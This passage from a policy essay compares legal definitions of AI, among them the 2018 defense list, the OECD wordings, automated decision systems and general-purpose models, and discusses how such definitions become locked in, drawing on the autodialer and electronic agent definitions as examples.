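The conference paper's finding that states rarely copy from one another and Gluck and colleagues' finding that most states start from the OECD's definition of AI can both be true. Comparisons of whole bills easily miss a shared definition, and states can take one directly from the OECD without copying one another. The conference paper is good evidence against wholesale copying between states, but it doesn't establish how many of them share a definition.

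### School guidance as a comparison

State education departments have copied more openly. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico that advise schools on using AI. TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative, offers a template for such guidance. Wyoming used the template's text word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapted it. Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI.

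Memon and colleagues also compared the wording directly and found 6,239 ten-word phrases shared with TeachAI's text. This count overstates the amount of copying because the phrases overlap, so a single copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them. At least three of the 36 documents, or 8%, reuse substantial text from one template, compared with at most 1.4% of the AI bills for three templates combined. The studies used different tests, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

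The departments borrowed less from each other. Their documents cite other states 61 times, but only eight of those citations acknowledge taking something specific, such as a policy template or a passage of text. Most just point readers to another state's work. Oregon, North Carolina and Washington, which published early, were among the most cited.

Departments may copy more than legislatures do because they can issue guidance without a committee hearing or a vote, which gives opponents fewer chances to force a rewrite. Guidance is also not binding, so using a text that doesn't quite fit causes fewer problems. Departments can revise guidance without passing a bill, yet fewer than half of the documents commit to a regular review.

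### Support for the first two premises

The evidence for the first premise is weak if it means that legislators introduce whole templates as AI bills. Only about one bill in seventy was highly similar to any of the three templates, and some of those bills were probably older than the template they matched. The premise is more plausible for single clauses, such as Workday's "controlling factor" and the self-testing exception, but the evidence is a set of individual cases, and nobody has counted how common such cases are.

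The second premise has better support, though states often seem to copy definitions without the rest of the bill. The conference paper found that definitions made up most of the little text that states copied from each other. The reverse also happens, since a state can enact ALEC's act in full without getting a definition of AI. The worry about lock-in therefore doesn't depend on states copying whole bills, because a few dozen shared words are enough if they determine what a law covers.

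## Four families of AI definitions

A sponsor who copies only a bill's definition leaves out the rest of the bill, which explained the definition's purpose. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, traces the main legal definitions of AI to their origins. In it, a dozen experts examine four families of definitions. According to its introduction, laws and bills that define AI "almost invariably" use a member of one of these families. This is an informed judgment rather than a count, and many laws combine wording from several families.

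The four families differ in what makes something count as AI. The 2018 defense list describes systems that resemble a thinking person or a rational agent. The OECD's definition describes how a machine turns inputs into outputs. An "automated decision system" is any computation that helps make a decision, and a "general-purpose AI model" is a model that can do many tasks.

### The 2018 defense list

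In section 238 of the defense act of August 2018, Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to plan and coordinate the department's work on AI, as CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone* (2018) describes. The section has its own definition, under which AI "includes":

- systems that work in "varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or that learn from data
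- systems that do tasks calling for "human-like" abilities, such as perceiving, planning, learning or communicating
- systems "designed to think or act like a human", including neural networks
- techniques, such as machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task"
- systems "designed to act rationally", such as software agents that plan and act to achieve goals

The wide scope suited a law about plans and budgets. If the list covered too much software, the department would coordinate a few projects unnecessarily, but no company would be fined. But Cavello and colleagues see a risk of "AI washing", in which an office calls ordinary software AI to get money for it.

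Section 238 also required the Secretary to produce a definition of AI by August 2019, so Congress apparently didn't intend the list to be the government's final definition. The January 2019 update of the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) still reported that the government had no official definition.

The list was partly copied from a pair of December 2017 bills, which already defined AI with much of the same wording, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bills would have created an advisory committee on AI but never became law. In their definition, AI systems "may solve" human-like tasks. The 2018 act made solving such tasks a separate item, so a system that solves one counts as AI on that basis alone.

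The first AI definition in federal law summarized ideas that were at least 25 years old. The Service groups academic definitions from 1978 to 1993 under four headings: systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. Three of those headings reappear in the act almost word for word.

Later texts have mostly reused the list by citing it. Cavello and colleagues give as examples the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office on how agencies should use AI. Both apply a definition from a section on defense planning to a much wider range of government work.

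### The OECD's two wordings

The OECD adopted its definition of an "AI system" in May 2019 in a nonbinding recommendation to governments. It wanted a stable, shared basis for policy on trustworthy AI. The G20 used the definition the same year, and the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted it for the voluntary risk framework it published in January 2023.

In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, the OECD's member countries approved a revision. The OECD gave a reason for each change:

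| 2019 | 2023 | The OECD's reason |
|---|---|---|
| "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems can acquire objectives that nobody programmed directly |
| "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Inputs, including rules and data, play an important role |
| No mention of content | "content" among the examples of outputs | To confirm that the definition covers generative AI |
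| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing while in use |

The change to "objectives" reflects how developers build chatbots. Nobody writes ChatGPT's objectives into its code. According to the OECD, it acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. In Cavello and colleagues, machine-learning researcher Margaret Mitchell finds "implicit objectives" unclear and regrets that the new text no longer mentions the people who build these systems.

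Adding "content" probably changed less than it seems to. The OECD describes content as "technically, a sub-set" of the outputs already on the list, which would mean that the 2019 wording covered chatbots too. Adding "such as" before the list in 2023 may matter more in the long run. It opened a list that had been closed in 2019, so a new kind of output doesn't need a new amendment.

The word "infers" could make the greatest legal difference. Under the 2019 wording, a machine that made recommendations for a human purpose qualified no matter how it produced them. The 2023 wording requires it to infer how to generate them, and official bodies disagree about what "infer" means. The OECD says a system infers when it processes an input through "one or more models and underlying algorithms", which describes a lot of software.

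The EU put the 2023 wording into its AI Act, where it has a narrower meaning. (The handbook's entry on the 2019 text lists the AI Act among its users, but the act uses the 2023 terms "infers" and "implicit objectives".) The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that "infers how to" refers to how a system is built. Its builders must have used techniques such as machine learning, or reasoning from knowledge that experts encoded. A recital, or explanatory note at the start of the act, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The definition therefore covers an early medical program that reasons from doctors' encoded knowledge, but not a program that only carries out a fixed list of instructions.

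Colorado's 2024 act also follows the revision. It covers any machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs", and it also includes the terms "explicit or implicit", "content" and "physical". The Colorado, EU and OECD definitions belong to the same family but set different tests. The EU requires some autonomy, the OECD mentions it only in a separate sentence about how systems vary, and Colorado leaves out both autonomy and adaptiveness.

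MultiState's *AI Policy Defined* also treats the OECD's definition as the starting point for nearly all state bills, but it quotes the wording of NIST's framework, in which a system generates outputs "for a given set of objectives". NIST's definition dropped "human-defined" ten months before the OECD's did, but it doesn't include "infers" or "content". MultiState finds NIST's phrasing nearly verbatim in most state bills, including Colorado's law, although Colorado plainly uses the OECD's later wording. A count of states that use "the OECD definition" can therefore mix at least three wordings.

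Some bills use their own definitions. One in Georgia defined AI as a system that "emulates the capability of a person" to take in information and then uses that information to imitate human thought. This definition is closer to the 2018 defense list.

States that copied the word "infers" did not enact the explanations of what it means. A Colorado judge could consult the EU's recital or the OECD's account but wouldn't have to follow either, and the two support different readings of the word.

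### The federal definition that Congress left alone

Congress enacted the OECD's 2019 wording, shortly before it went out of date, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The Act, which became law on January 1, 2021, coordinates AI research and policy across federal agencies. Its definition uses the main sentence of the OECD definition and adds that AI systems perceive environments, "abstract such perceptions into models" and use those models "to formulate options for information or action".

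The definition in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) still refers to "human-defined objectives", and the notes list no amendment. Other texts have since made it more important. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 adopted the definition by reference, nine days before the OECD's members approved the revised wording. Cavello and colleagues count six executive orders by Biden and Trump from 2023 to 2025 that use the federal definition.

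Federal law therefore has two AI definitions in active use, from 2018 and 2020, both older than the one Colorado chose in 2024. Nathan C. Walker, who wrote the handbook's entry on the 2020 act, thinks it was a mistake for the 2022 act and the 2025 memorandum to cite the defense list. But that list is still in force, and Congress chose it again in 2022, so his objection is more about policy than law. Walker wants Congress to update the 2020 text and proposes "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", which would keep the reference to people while allowing for systems that work out their own intermediate goals.

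Agencies have limited power to update the definition. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The handbook concludes that legislators now have to get definitions right in the statute's text.

The wording stayed the same after its source was revised, which looks like lock-in. But the evidence doesn't show that anyone tried hard to change it and failed. Congress would have had little reason to hurry if the wording still covered the systems it cared about.

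### Automated decision systems

The Algorithmic Accountability Act, introduced in Congress in April 2019, would have made companies check certain algorithms for bias and other harms. Its sponsors were responding to cases such as a hiring algorithm at Amazon that produced discriminatory results. Because they cared more about what software did to people than about whether it was intelligent, the bill defined an "automated decision system" as any "computational process" that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" with an impact on consumers. Machine learning was only one example, alongside statistics and "other data processing".

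The bill failed, but its definition spread. Its sponsors brought back revised versions in 2022 and 2025. According to Cavello and colleagues, the definition influenced Connecticut's 2024 AI bill and a 2025 California bill, and several federal proposals referred to the 2022 version. That version covers anything that "uses computation" if the result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". Neither the original definition nor the 2022 one depends on a particular technique, so no one had to rewrite them when chatbots arrived.

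California put a narrower member of this family into force through its privacy law. The legislature had told the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) but never defined the term. The agency finished its rules in September 2025. ADMT is computer technology that handles personal information and takes over a decision from people, either entirely or "substantially". A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must:

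- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to change the decision

The clerk in the earlier example, who only glances at the ranking of a landlord's applicants, would fail this test, so the landlord's software would be ADMT. A hospital's software would fall outside the definition if the recruiter using it understands its ranking, also reads the applications and can overrule it. The 2019 federal bill would have covered both systems, because each "facilitates" the decision.

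California's definition also excludes 14 everyday technologies, from web hosting and firewalls to calculators and spreadsheets, "provided that they do not replace human decisionmaking". Industry groups had wanted firmer exclusions. All 14 also appear in the list of exempt technologies in Colorado's 2024 act, as MultiState reports it. Some may come from the 2022 federal bill, which excluded "passive computing infrastructure" such as web hosting, networking and data storage. MultiState calls Colorado's list a template for other states, and Connecticut's 2025 bill copied most of it. The overlap between California and Colorado shows that wording moves between families, since Colorado's definition of AI comes from the OECD and California's ADMT rule descends from the accountability bill. It doesn't show whether either state borrowed from the other.

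### General-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and organized it around each system's intended purpose. ChatGPT had no single purpose, so negotiators had to add a category for the models behind such products. The final act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The definition excludes models used for research or prototyping "before they are placed on the market".

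The handbook puts two American texts in this family, though it is harder to show here that the definitions share a source. One is the "dual-use foundation model" in Biden's 2023 order, which was meant for monitoring threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The order came out before the EU enacted its definition. The other is California's 2025 law on frontier models. Miranda Bogen, who wrote the entry on it, traces its term "foundation model" to a 2021 paper from Stanford University.

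California's three criteria probably have mixed origins. A foundation model must be "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The first and third closely follow the Stanford paper, while Bogen thinks the EU's debates influenced the second. California then narrows the group with a compute threshold. Its definition has no exception for research before release.

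### Five hard cases

Five invented cases show where the four definitions part ways:

- A landlord's spreadsheet rejects every applicant who earns less than three times the rent. The landlord wrote the rule and doesn't review the rejections.
- A bank calculates credit scores with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, fitted to records of past loans.
- A chatbot built on a large language model answers questions and drafts letters.
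- A retailer tells an agent to reduce the number of returned goods. The agent decides on its own to find the customers who return the most and stop offering them free shipping.
- An AI company runs a hundred agents on a model it hasn't released. They divide up the work of improving the company's training software.

The table applies only the words of each definition and ignores other limits, such as the fact that section 238 concerns the Defense Department.

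| Case | 2018 defense list | OECD "AI system" | 2019 "automated decision system" | EU "general-purpose AI model" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based spreadsheet | Arguably: it approximates a cognitive task | 2019: yes, it makes decisions. 2023: probably not, unless applying a rule is inferring | Yes: data processing that decides about consumers | No: it does one task |
| Regression credit score | Yes: it learns from data | 2019: yes, it makes predictions. 2023: yes on a plain reading, but disputed in the EU | Yes: it uses statistics | No: it does one task |
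| Chatbot | Yes: it is a neural network and communicates | 2019: yes, if text is a prediction. 2023: yes, it generates content | Only if it helps to make a decision that affects consumers | Yes for the model, no for the product around it |
| Agent that sets its own subgoals | Yes: it plans and acts to achieve goals | 2019: probably, since a person set the main goal. 2023: yes, objectives can be implicit | Yes, if withdrawing free shipping is a "decision" | Yes for the model, no for the tools and planning software |
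| Group of agents before release | Yes: release is irrelevant | Yes in both: they act in a virtual environment | No: they decide nothing about consumers | No: the research exception applies |

The last row also raises the question of whether a hundred agents are one system or a hundred. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for systems made up of several coordinated agents. OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* maps the features of both onto the existing definition of an AI system. That supports treating the group as one system. But none of the four definitions settles the question, and a law that required a risk assessment for each system would need to settle it.

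### When a definition covers too much

The spreadsheet is the standard example of software that an overly broad definition of AI would cover. Comparing an income with a rent is a cognitive task when a clerk does it, so a formula that makes the same comparison arguably fits the defense list's item on approximating a cognitive task. Cavello and colleagues warn that this item could cover rule-based systems and basic statistics.

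The 2019 OECD wording has the same problem, but the federal version mostly avoids it because a system that only compares two numbers doesn't "abstract such perceptions into models". The EU avoids it through its interpretation of "infers". Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* summarizes the guidelines as excluding basic data processing without learning, reasoning or modeling. Better wording still leaves some odd results. Mitchell thinks the 2023 OECD text still covers traditional weather forecasting based on the equations of physics, which few people would call AI.

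A definition of AI wide enough to cover spreadsheets is right for a law about unfair decisions, but a law about the special risks of machine learning has no reason to include them. B Cavello, who wrote the handbook's entry on the 2022 accountability bill, defends the bill's breadth on the ground that a spreadsheet is a consequential technology when someone uses it to make consequential decisions. A rejected applicant has lost the apartment whether the landlord used a spreadsheet or a neural network.

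It is also harder than it looks to exclude spreadsheets and keep credit scores. A logistic regression estimates the chance that a borrower will default as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is a weighted sum of facts about the borrower. Suppose the bank's software has found these weights:

z = −4 + 0.9 × (missed payments) + 3 × (share of credit limit used)

For a borrower who missed two payments and uses half the limit, z is −0.7 and p, the estimated chance of default, is about 0.33. Suppose an experienced loan officer guesses the same three weights and types them into a spreadsheet. Each borrower gets the same score from both tools, so a rejected borrower could not tell which one the lender had used. Yet if "infers how to" refers to how a system was built, only the bank's version could be AI, because its weights came from data rather than a person's guesses.

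### When a definition covers too little

The EU may have gone too far in the other direction. In its guidelines, the European Commission counts supervised learning, in which software learns from labeled examples, among the techniques that make a system AI, and it gives fraud detection as an example. A regression fitted to loans labeled "repaid" or "defaulted" seems to be supervised learning too. But the guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods".

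In February, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) replied in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression is within the definition. The July 2025 version of the guidelines still contains the disputed passage. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. ICCL seems to have the better argument on the wording of the act, since fitting a regression is a way to derive a model from data. If the exclusion did cover credit scores, a definition meant to leave out simple software would also leave out one of the most familiar ways software affects people's lives.

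The agents in the laboratory may be more capable than anything on the market, but the EU's general-purpose category doesn't include their model while it is used only for research before release. That makes sense for duties owed to customers, because there are no customers yet, but less sense for risks that arise inside the company. California's definition of a foundation model has no such exception, so an unreleased model can qualify if it meets the other criteria. The accountability bill's definition also leaves these agents out, but that is because its sponsors were trying to protect consumers, not because of a drafting error.

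A size requirement can also exclude dangerous systems. Biden's order covered only models with "at least tens of billions of parameters", the adjustable numbers inside a model. A smaller model that was just as useful for designing a weapon would have fallen outside the definition, even though the definition was written to address that danger.

Laws that cover models can miss what developers build around them. A chatbot product may include filters and software that chooses between several models, and an agent also has tools. Bogen notes that California's law may not cover these parts, or groups of small models that become more capable by working together. The retailer's agent can act on customers only because it has planning software and access to their accounts.

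### When the reason is out of date

A definition can also cover the right system for reasons that no longer describe it well. The defense list covers chatbots because they are neural networks or because they communicate like people. The federal definition covers them if text counts as a "prediction", which is a fair description because a language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Walker accepts this argument but worries that the definition could be misread because it omits the word "generate". This is a small defect, because to escape the definition a company would have to persuade a court that a chatbot makes no predictions, recommendations or decisions.

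The federal definition fits agents less easily, but it still covers the retailer's agent. It requires only that a system "can" make decisions for "human-defined objectives," and a person told the agent to reduce returns. Walker objects that the phrase doesn't fit systems that increasingly set goals for themselves, but the definition doesn't require a person to have chosen every step.

The accountability bill has a similar weak point because it never defines "decision". Cavello thinks legislators may need to revisit the word now that agents carry out actions. The retailer's agent changes what some customers pay for shipping without issuing a ruling about anyone. An early summary of the 2022 bill suggests that the sponsors meant to include such effects, but a company could argue that an action is not a decision.

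*Mind the Gap* (2026) takes a more pessimistic view of agents, surveying official definitions and arguing that their technical errors have produced a "definitional gap". But an inaccurate description can still cover the right systems, and both OECD wordings probably cover the retailer's agent. *Mind the Gap* offers a replacement based on documentation from six AI developers, in which an agentic system pursues "defined goals" with little human intervention "once objectives are set". This describes today's agents better than the federal definition does, but like that definition, it assumes that the main objective is set at the start. If systems began to choose their own main objectives, both definitions could stop covering them even if the wording stayed the same.

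## What lock-in is and what causes it

A legal definition is locked in when three conditions hold: it remains in force, it fits poorly with what the law is meant to cover, and legislators writing the law today without an earlier text would choose different words. An old definition does not necessarily meet these conditions. Congress has never revised its 2020 definition of AI, for example, but the wording still covers chatbots and agents tolerably well.

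Virginia's definition of profiling meets the first condition but hardly meets the second, because it is broad enough to cover a modern AI model. This stability is useful because companies and courts can work with the same words from year to year. Colorado's "high-risk" tier fails the first condition, regardless of how well it fit, because the legislature replaced it before it took effect.

The third condition is the hardest to check, because a clause that critics call a mistake may be what a majority still wants. Some clauses are also deliberately hard to change. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, cite a suggestion by the economist Oliver Williamson that people may make a political bargain hard to alter to bind each other to it. One possible test is what states choose when they first legislate on a subject. But many of them copy older wording, as Oklahoma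 and Alabama did with five-year-old privacy language, so their laws don't really reflect a fresh choice.

Lock-in also differs from convergence, since a single legislature can be stuck with a definition that nobody else uses.

Economists treat lock-in as a form of path dependence, in which earlier choices affect later options. This is often harmless. If two videotape formats are equally good and everyone ends up with the one that got ahead early, nobody has lost anything. Other choices turn out badly in ways nobody could have known at the time. For Liebowitz and Margolis, the only real failure is a "remediable" error, where people don't adopt a feasible alternative that somebody knew or knows about and that is worth more than it costs to adopt.

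By this standard, states should keep some locked-in definitions. Suppose every state would define AI differently if it were starting today, but rewriting the laws and reclassifying every company's software would cost more than the better wording would save. States would be right to keep the old definition, even if they regretted adopting it. Lock-in is a problem when a definition stays in force even though changing it would save more than it would cost.

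### Learning and network benefits

A clause can become more valuable simply because other people use it. Kahan and Klausner (1996), in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, describe two ways this happens with the standard terms in company charters and bond contracts. Learning benefits come from past use, because earlier users have found the drafting errors, courts have ruled on what the words mean, and investors know the term. A term also has network benefits if many companies keep using it in the future, since lawyers will stay familiar with it and courts will go on clarifying how it applies as business changes.

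Learning and network benefits both carry over to statutes fairly well, because courts can consult other states' rulings on the same words. Kahan and Klausner point out that only later users gain learning benefits from earlier ones, while earlier and later users both gain network benefits from each other. A state that drops a shared definition therefore makes it slightly less useful to the states that keep it.

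Such benefits can keep an obsolete clause in place. Suppose a better definition would be worth 3 points to a state on its merits, and each other state with the same wording, old or new, adds 0.2 points. If ten other states use the old text, a state that switches alone loses 2 points and gains 3, so it switches. If twenty others use it, the state would lose 4 points, so it keeps the old text, although all 21 states would be 3 points better off if they switched together. Kahan and Klausner write that an existing term can block improvement "within some threshold of adequacy". In the example, twenty other states using the old text would block any improvement worth less than 4 points.

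For AI definitions these benefits are probably still small. Laws from 2024 and 2025 have had little time to collect court rulings.

Drafters may also have their own reasons to prefer standard terms. Kahan and Klausner argue that clients judge a lawyer largely by how contracts turn out, and that a standard term usually has a narrower range of outcomes than a new one. A cautious lawyer may therefore use the standard term even when a new one would serve the client better on average. Lawyers in a legislature's drafting office don't compete for clients, but they may also prefer standard terms, because a clause that another state has enacted is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

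Kahan and Klausner make no claim about how strong these effects are, but later work on contracts suggests that they matter. Nyarko (2019), in *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, studied half a million important agreements that companies had reported to the federal securities regulator. Most did not specify which court would hear a dispute, and Nyarko attributes this to "sticky" drafting, in which new contracts rarely improve on earlier ones. *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, a book about standard-form contracts, describes drafters who fail to revise a clause even after a court has misread it. A legislature could easily leave bad wording in place too, since changing it takes a committee hearing and a floor vote, which these drafters did not need.

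### What people build on a definition

David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares an organization's shared communication codes to long-lived equipment. A legal definition is a code of this kind. Companies, courts and other laws come to depend on it, and each one makes it harder to replace.

Companies spend money to comply with a legal definition. According to *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, David's earlier work listed investments that are hard to reverse among the conditions for path dependence. Suppose a bank has spent $300,000 sorting its software into systems that a law covers and systems that it doesn't, and pays $50,000 a year to keep the list current. A better definition would cut the yearly cost to $30,000, but the bank would have to sort everything again for $100,000. The original $300,000 is already spent and shouldn't affect the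 decision, but the bank would need five years of savings to recover the $100,000. If it expects another revision before then, it has a good reason to lobby against the change, even though the new definition might protect borrowers much better, because that benefit doesn't appear in the bank's accounts.

Court rulings can strengthen or weaken lock-in. Each ruling makes the existing wording clearer, so new wording looks riskier by comparison. A court can also stretch an outdated clause to fit new facts, as judges did when they applied the old sales law to a software license. The law then works better, but legislators have less reason to amend it. A court can instead refuse to stretch the clause and leave the problem to the legislature.

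A definition also becomes harder to change when other laws cite it instead of repeating it. The Uniform Law Commission, then called the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, cited the Commercial Code this way in its *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). The Act treats someone who controls a certain type of electronic record as its "holder", and defines that word by citing Section 1-201(20) of the Code. If a state rewrites that section, it may also change people's rights under the Act. If it only renumbers the section, the citation points to the wrong clause until someone corrects it. Before amending a widely cited definition, drafters have to find every law that relies on it and decide whether each one should change.

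### When many legislatures have to act

A state can amend its own law at any time, but a company that operates nationwide has to deal with an outdated definition until the last state has dropped it. Railways had a similar problem. *Path Dependence* reports that new lines nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, and that railways were reluctant to change the gauge of existing lines unless their neighbors did too.

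A simple model shows how much the number of states matters. Suppose each state with an outdated clause has a 20% chance of repairing it in any year, whatever the other states do. The chance that one state has made the repair by the end of year t is 1 − 0.8^t, and the chance that all n states have is (1 − 0.8^t)^n. To get the expected wait for the last repair, add up, year by year, the chance that at least one state still has the old clause:

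E(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − 0.8^t)^n], for t = 0, 1, 2, …

The expected wait until all states have repaired the clause is 5 years with one state, about 8.7 with three and about 16.6 with twenty. Each state takes five years on average, but the full wait depends on the slowest. After ten years, about 18 of the twenty states would have repaired it, and most of the remaining wait is for the last two.

But states don't act independently, and they can copy a fix as easily as they copied the original clause. Suppose that once any state has fixed the clause, the chance that each of the others will fix it rises to 50% a year.

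| States with the clause | Expected wait if states act independently | Expected wait if they copy the first repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 3 | 8.7 years | 4.5 years |
| 20 | 16.6 years | 6.4 years |

When states copy each other, three states finish sooner than one state would on its own, because any of the three may go first and the other two then follow quickly. Copying therefore removes most of the delay that having more states would otherwise cause.

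That result assumes that states are willing to go first. Network benefits make them less likely to do so, since the first state to leave a shared text loses the most. If each of the twenty states had only a 1% chance a year of making the first repair, and the others then each had a 50% chance a year of following, as before, the expected wait for all twenty would be about 11 years. Roughly half of that time would pass before any state acted.

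These probabilities are invented, but both patterns have happened. Connecticut's protections for minors spread to Colorado and Montana within two years. No state ever adopted the revised sales articles of the Commercial Code. The model also leaves out states that enact the old text in their first law on the subject, and those laws add to the number that need repair.

### Would a better definition win anyway?

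Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that remediable errors last long in a market. If a better arrangement is worth more than it costs, someone can profit by bringing it about and will pay others to switch.

Liebowitz and Margolis work through an example from the economist Brian Arthur. The first person to adopt technology A gets a payoff of 10, while the first to adopt technology B would get only 4. Both payoffs rise as more people join, but B's rises faster and passes A's after thirty adoptions. If each person in turn considers only the payoff they would get on joining, everyone picks A, and a large group ends up with the worse technology. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that people who know the payoffs, and expect more than thirty adopters, can all choose B, and nobody would then want to leave. This isn't a complete answer, because nobody would want to be the only one to leave A either. Their better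 point is that whoever owns B can subsidize the first users and recover the money from later ones.

Their main case is video recorders. Sony had virtually monopolized the American market with its Beta format for almost two years when RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977. VHS tapes could record for longer, and VHS was outselling Beta within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Beta's early lead did not protect it from a format that consumers preferred, even in a market with strong network benefits.

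The argument is weaker for legislation. Sony and its rivals owned their formats, so they could license them, cut prices and expect to earn the money back, but nobody owns a statutory definition. A sponsor who writes a better one can't charge the states that copy it or use the proceeds to compensate companies that would lose from the change. People who would benefit can lobby, as the technology industry did for Virginia's privacy text, but the wording that suits them may not serve the public best. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) themselves found no empirical support for claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes in private markets and added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

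Their test still sensibly puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls a definition locked in. That person should be able to name a better text and explain why changing to it would be worth the effort and expense. Two older definitions of technology have been in force long enough for us to apply the test.

### "Automatic telephone dialing system"

When Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991, telemarketers could use machines that made up ten-digit phone numbers and dialed them. The Act restricts the use of an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, to call cellphones, hospital rooms and emergency lines. It defines an autodialer as equipment with the capacity to "store or produce" phone numbers, "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them.

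Telemarketers later moved to lists of real numbers, which cost less to use. They loaded the lists into predictive dialers, which time each call so that a salesperson is free when somebody answers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, concluded in an order printed in the Federal Register (2003) that these machines were autodialers. It reasoned that the basic function, dialing "without human intervention", had not changed, and that Congress could not have meant the restrictions to disappear whenever a caller added a list. Benesch's *FCC's New Autodialer Definition Departs From Past Approach*, a law firm article, cites a court's observation that the new reading came from a change in technology, not from an amendment.

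According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is an Autodialer (Part II)?* (2021), federal appeals courts then split over whether "using a random or sequential number generator" applied to "store" as well as "produce". The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits held that it did, so a machine without a generator was not an autodialer. The Ninth and Second Circuits held that equipment could qualify by automatically dialing stored numbers.

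The Supreme Court settled the question in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had never had a Facebook account but received text messages about attempts to log in to one. Facebook's system sent the messages automatically, but to numbers it had stored. The justices unanimously held that an autodialer must use a number generator (Shanor, *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*). They feared that the broader reading would cover "virtually all modern cell phones", which can also store and dial numbers, and expose their owners to penalties of up to $1,500 a call. The Court acknowledged that number generators might be "senescent" but left it to Congress to update the law. The ruling left predictive dialers, by then the dominant technology, outside the definition.

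This definition clearly meets the first two conditions for lock-in. It had stood unchanged for thirty years, and the equipment that most telemarketers used fell outside it. It is less clear that legislators would reject it today. Perkins Coie's *Florida Significantly Narrows FTSA* reports that after the ruling several states enacted or amended telemarketing laws, some of which defined autodialers more broadly. Florida's, the first, applied to any automated system for the "selection or dialing" of phone numbers. It took effect in July 2021, but Benesch (2021) notes that the bill dated from February, before the Court ruled, so it was not simply a response. Florida then narrowed the wording in May 2023, according to Baker Donelson's *Florida Legislature Course Corrects with Amendments to the FTSA*. Legislators who started again chose different words, but they found that broad wording caused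 other problems.

One legislature wrote the definition and could have changed it, so copying did not cause the problem. The FCC's reading probably relieved much of the pressure to change the definition for 18 years, and once the Court had rejected that reading, companies with predictive dialers had a reason to defend the old text. The Congressional Research Service warned Congress in 2021 that any definition tied to a specific technology might need further amendments as callers found new equipment.

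Another phrase in the same provision has aged much better. The Act also restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", which describes what the person answering hears, not how a machine produces it. In 2026 the advocacy group Club for Growth petitioned the FCC to allow political robocalls to cellphones without prior consent, including calls with AI-generated voices. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) urges the FCC to refuse. The agency was still considering the request in October (ABC News, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026). The group would probably not need permission to use AI voices if the 1991 phrase didn't cover them.

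Legal terms written in plain words can also become outdated. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that text messages are not "telephone calls" when people sue over violations of the Act's do-not-call rules, as WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) reports. That phrase doesn't name a technique, but it still didn't keep up with the way companies contact people.

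### "Electronic agent"

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or similar automated tool that works "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without a person reviewing its actions or stepping in. The official comment gives the example of an online bookseller whose system takes and confirms an order. Under Section 14, two such agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing.

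The drafters had simple programs in mind. In their comment on the definition, they described an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own and generally held its user responsible for the results. But they also wrote that, within the "useful life" of the Act, developments in AI might produce agents "with the ability to act autonomously, and not just automatically". They quoted a 1996 article on computers that might learn from experience, modify their own programs and devise new instructions. If such agents appeared, the drafters wrote, courts could interpret the definition to recognize the new capabilities.

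Today's AI agents fit the definition with little need for courts to interpret it. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to keep the supply room stocked, and the agent chooses a seller and orders paper. It has initiated an action that nobody reviewed, so it is an electronic agent. Proskauer, a law firm, treats the Act as part of the well-established legal basis for purchases by AI agents.

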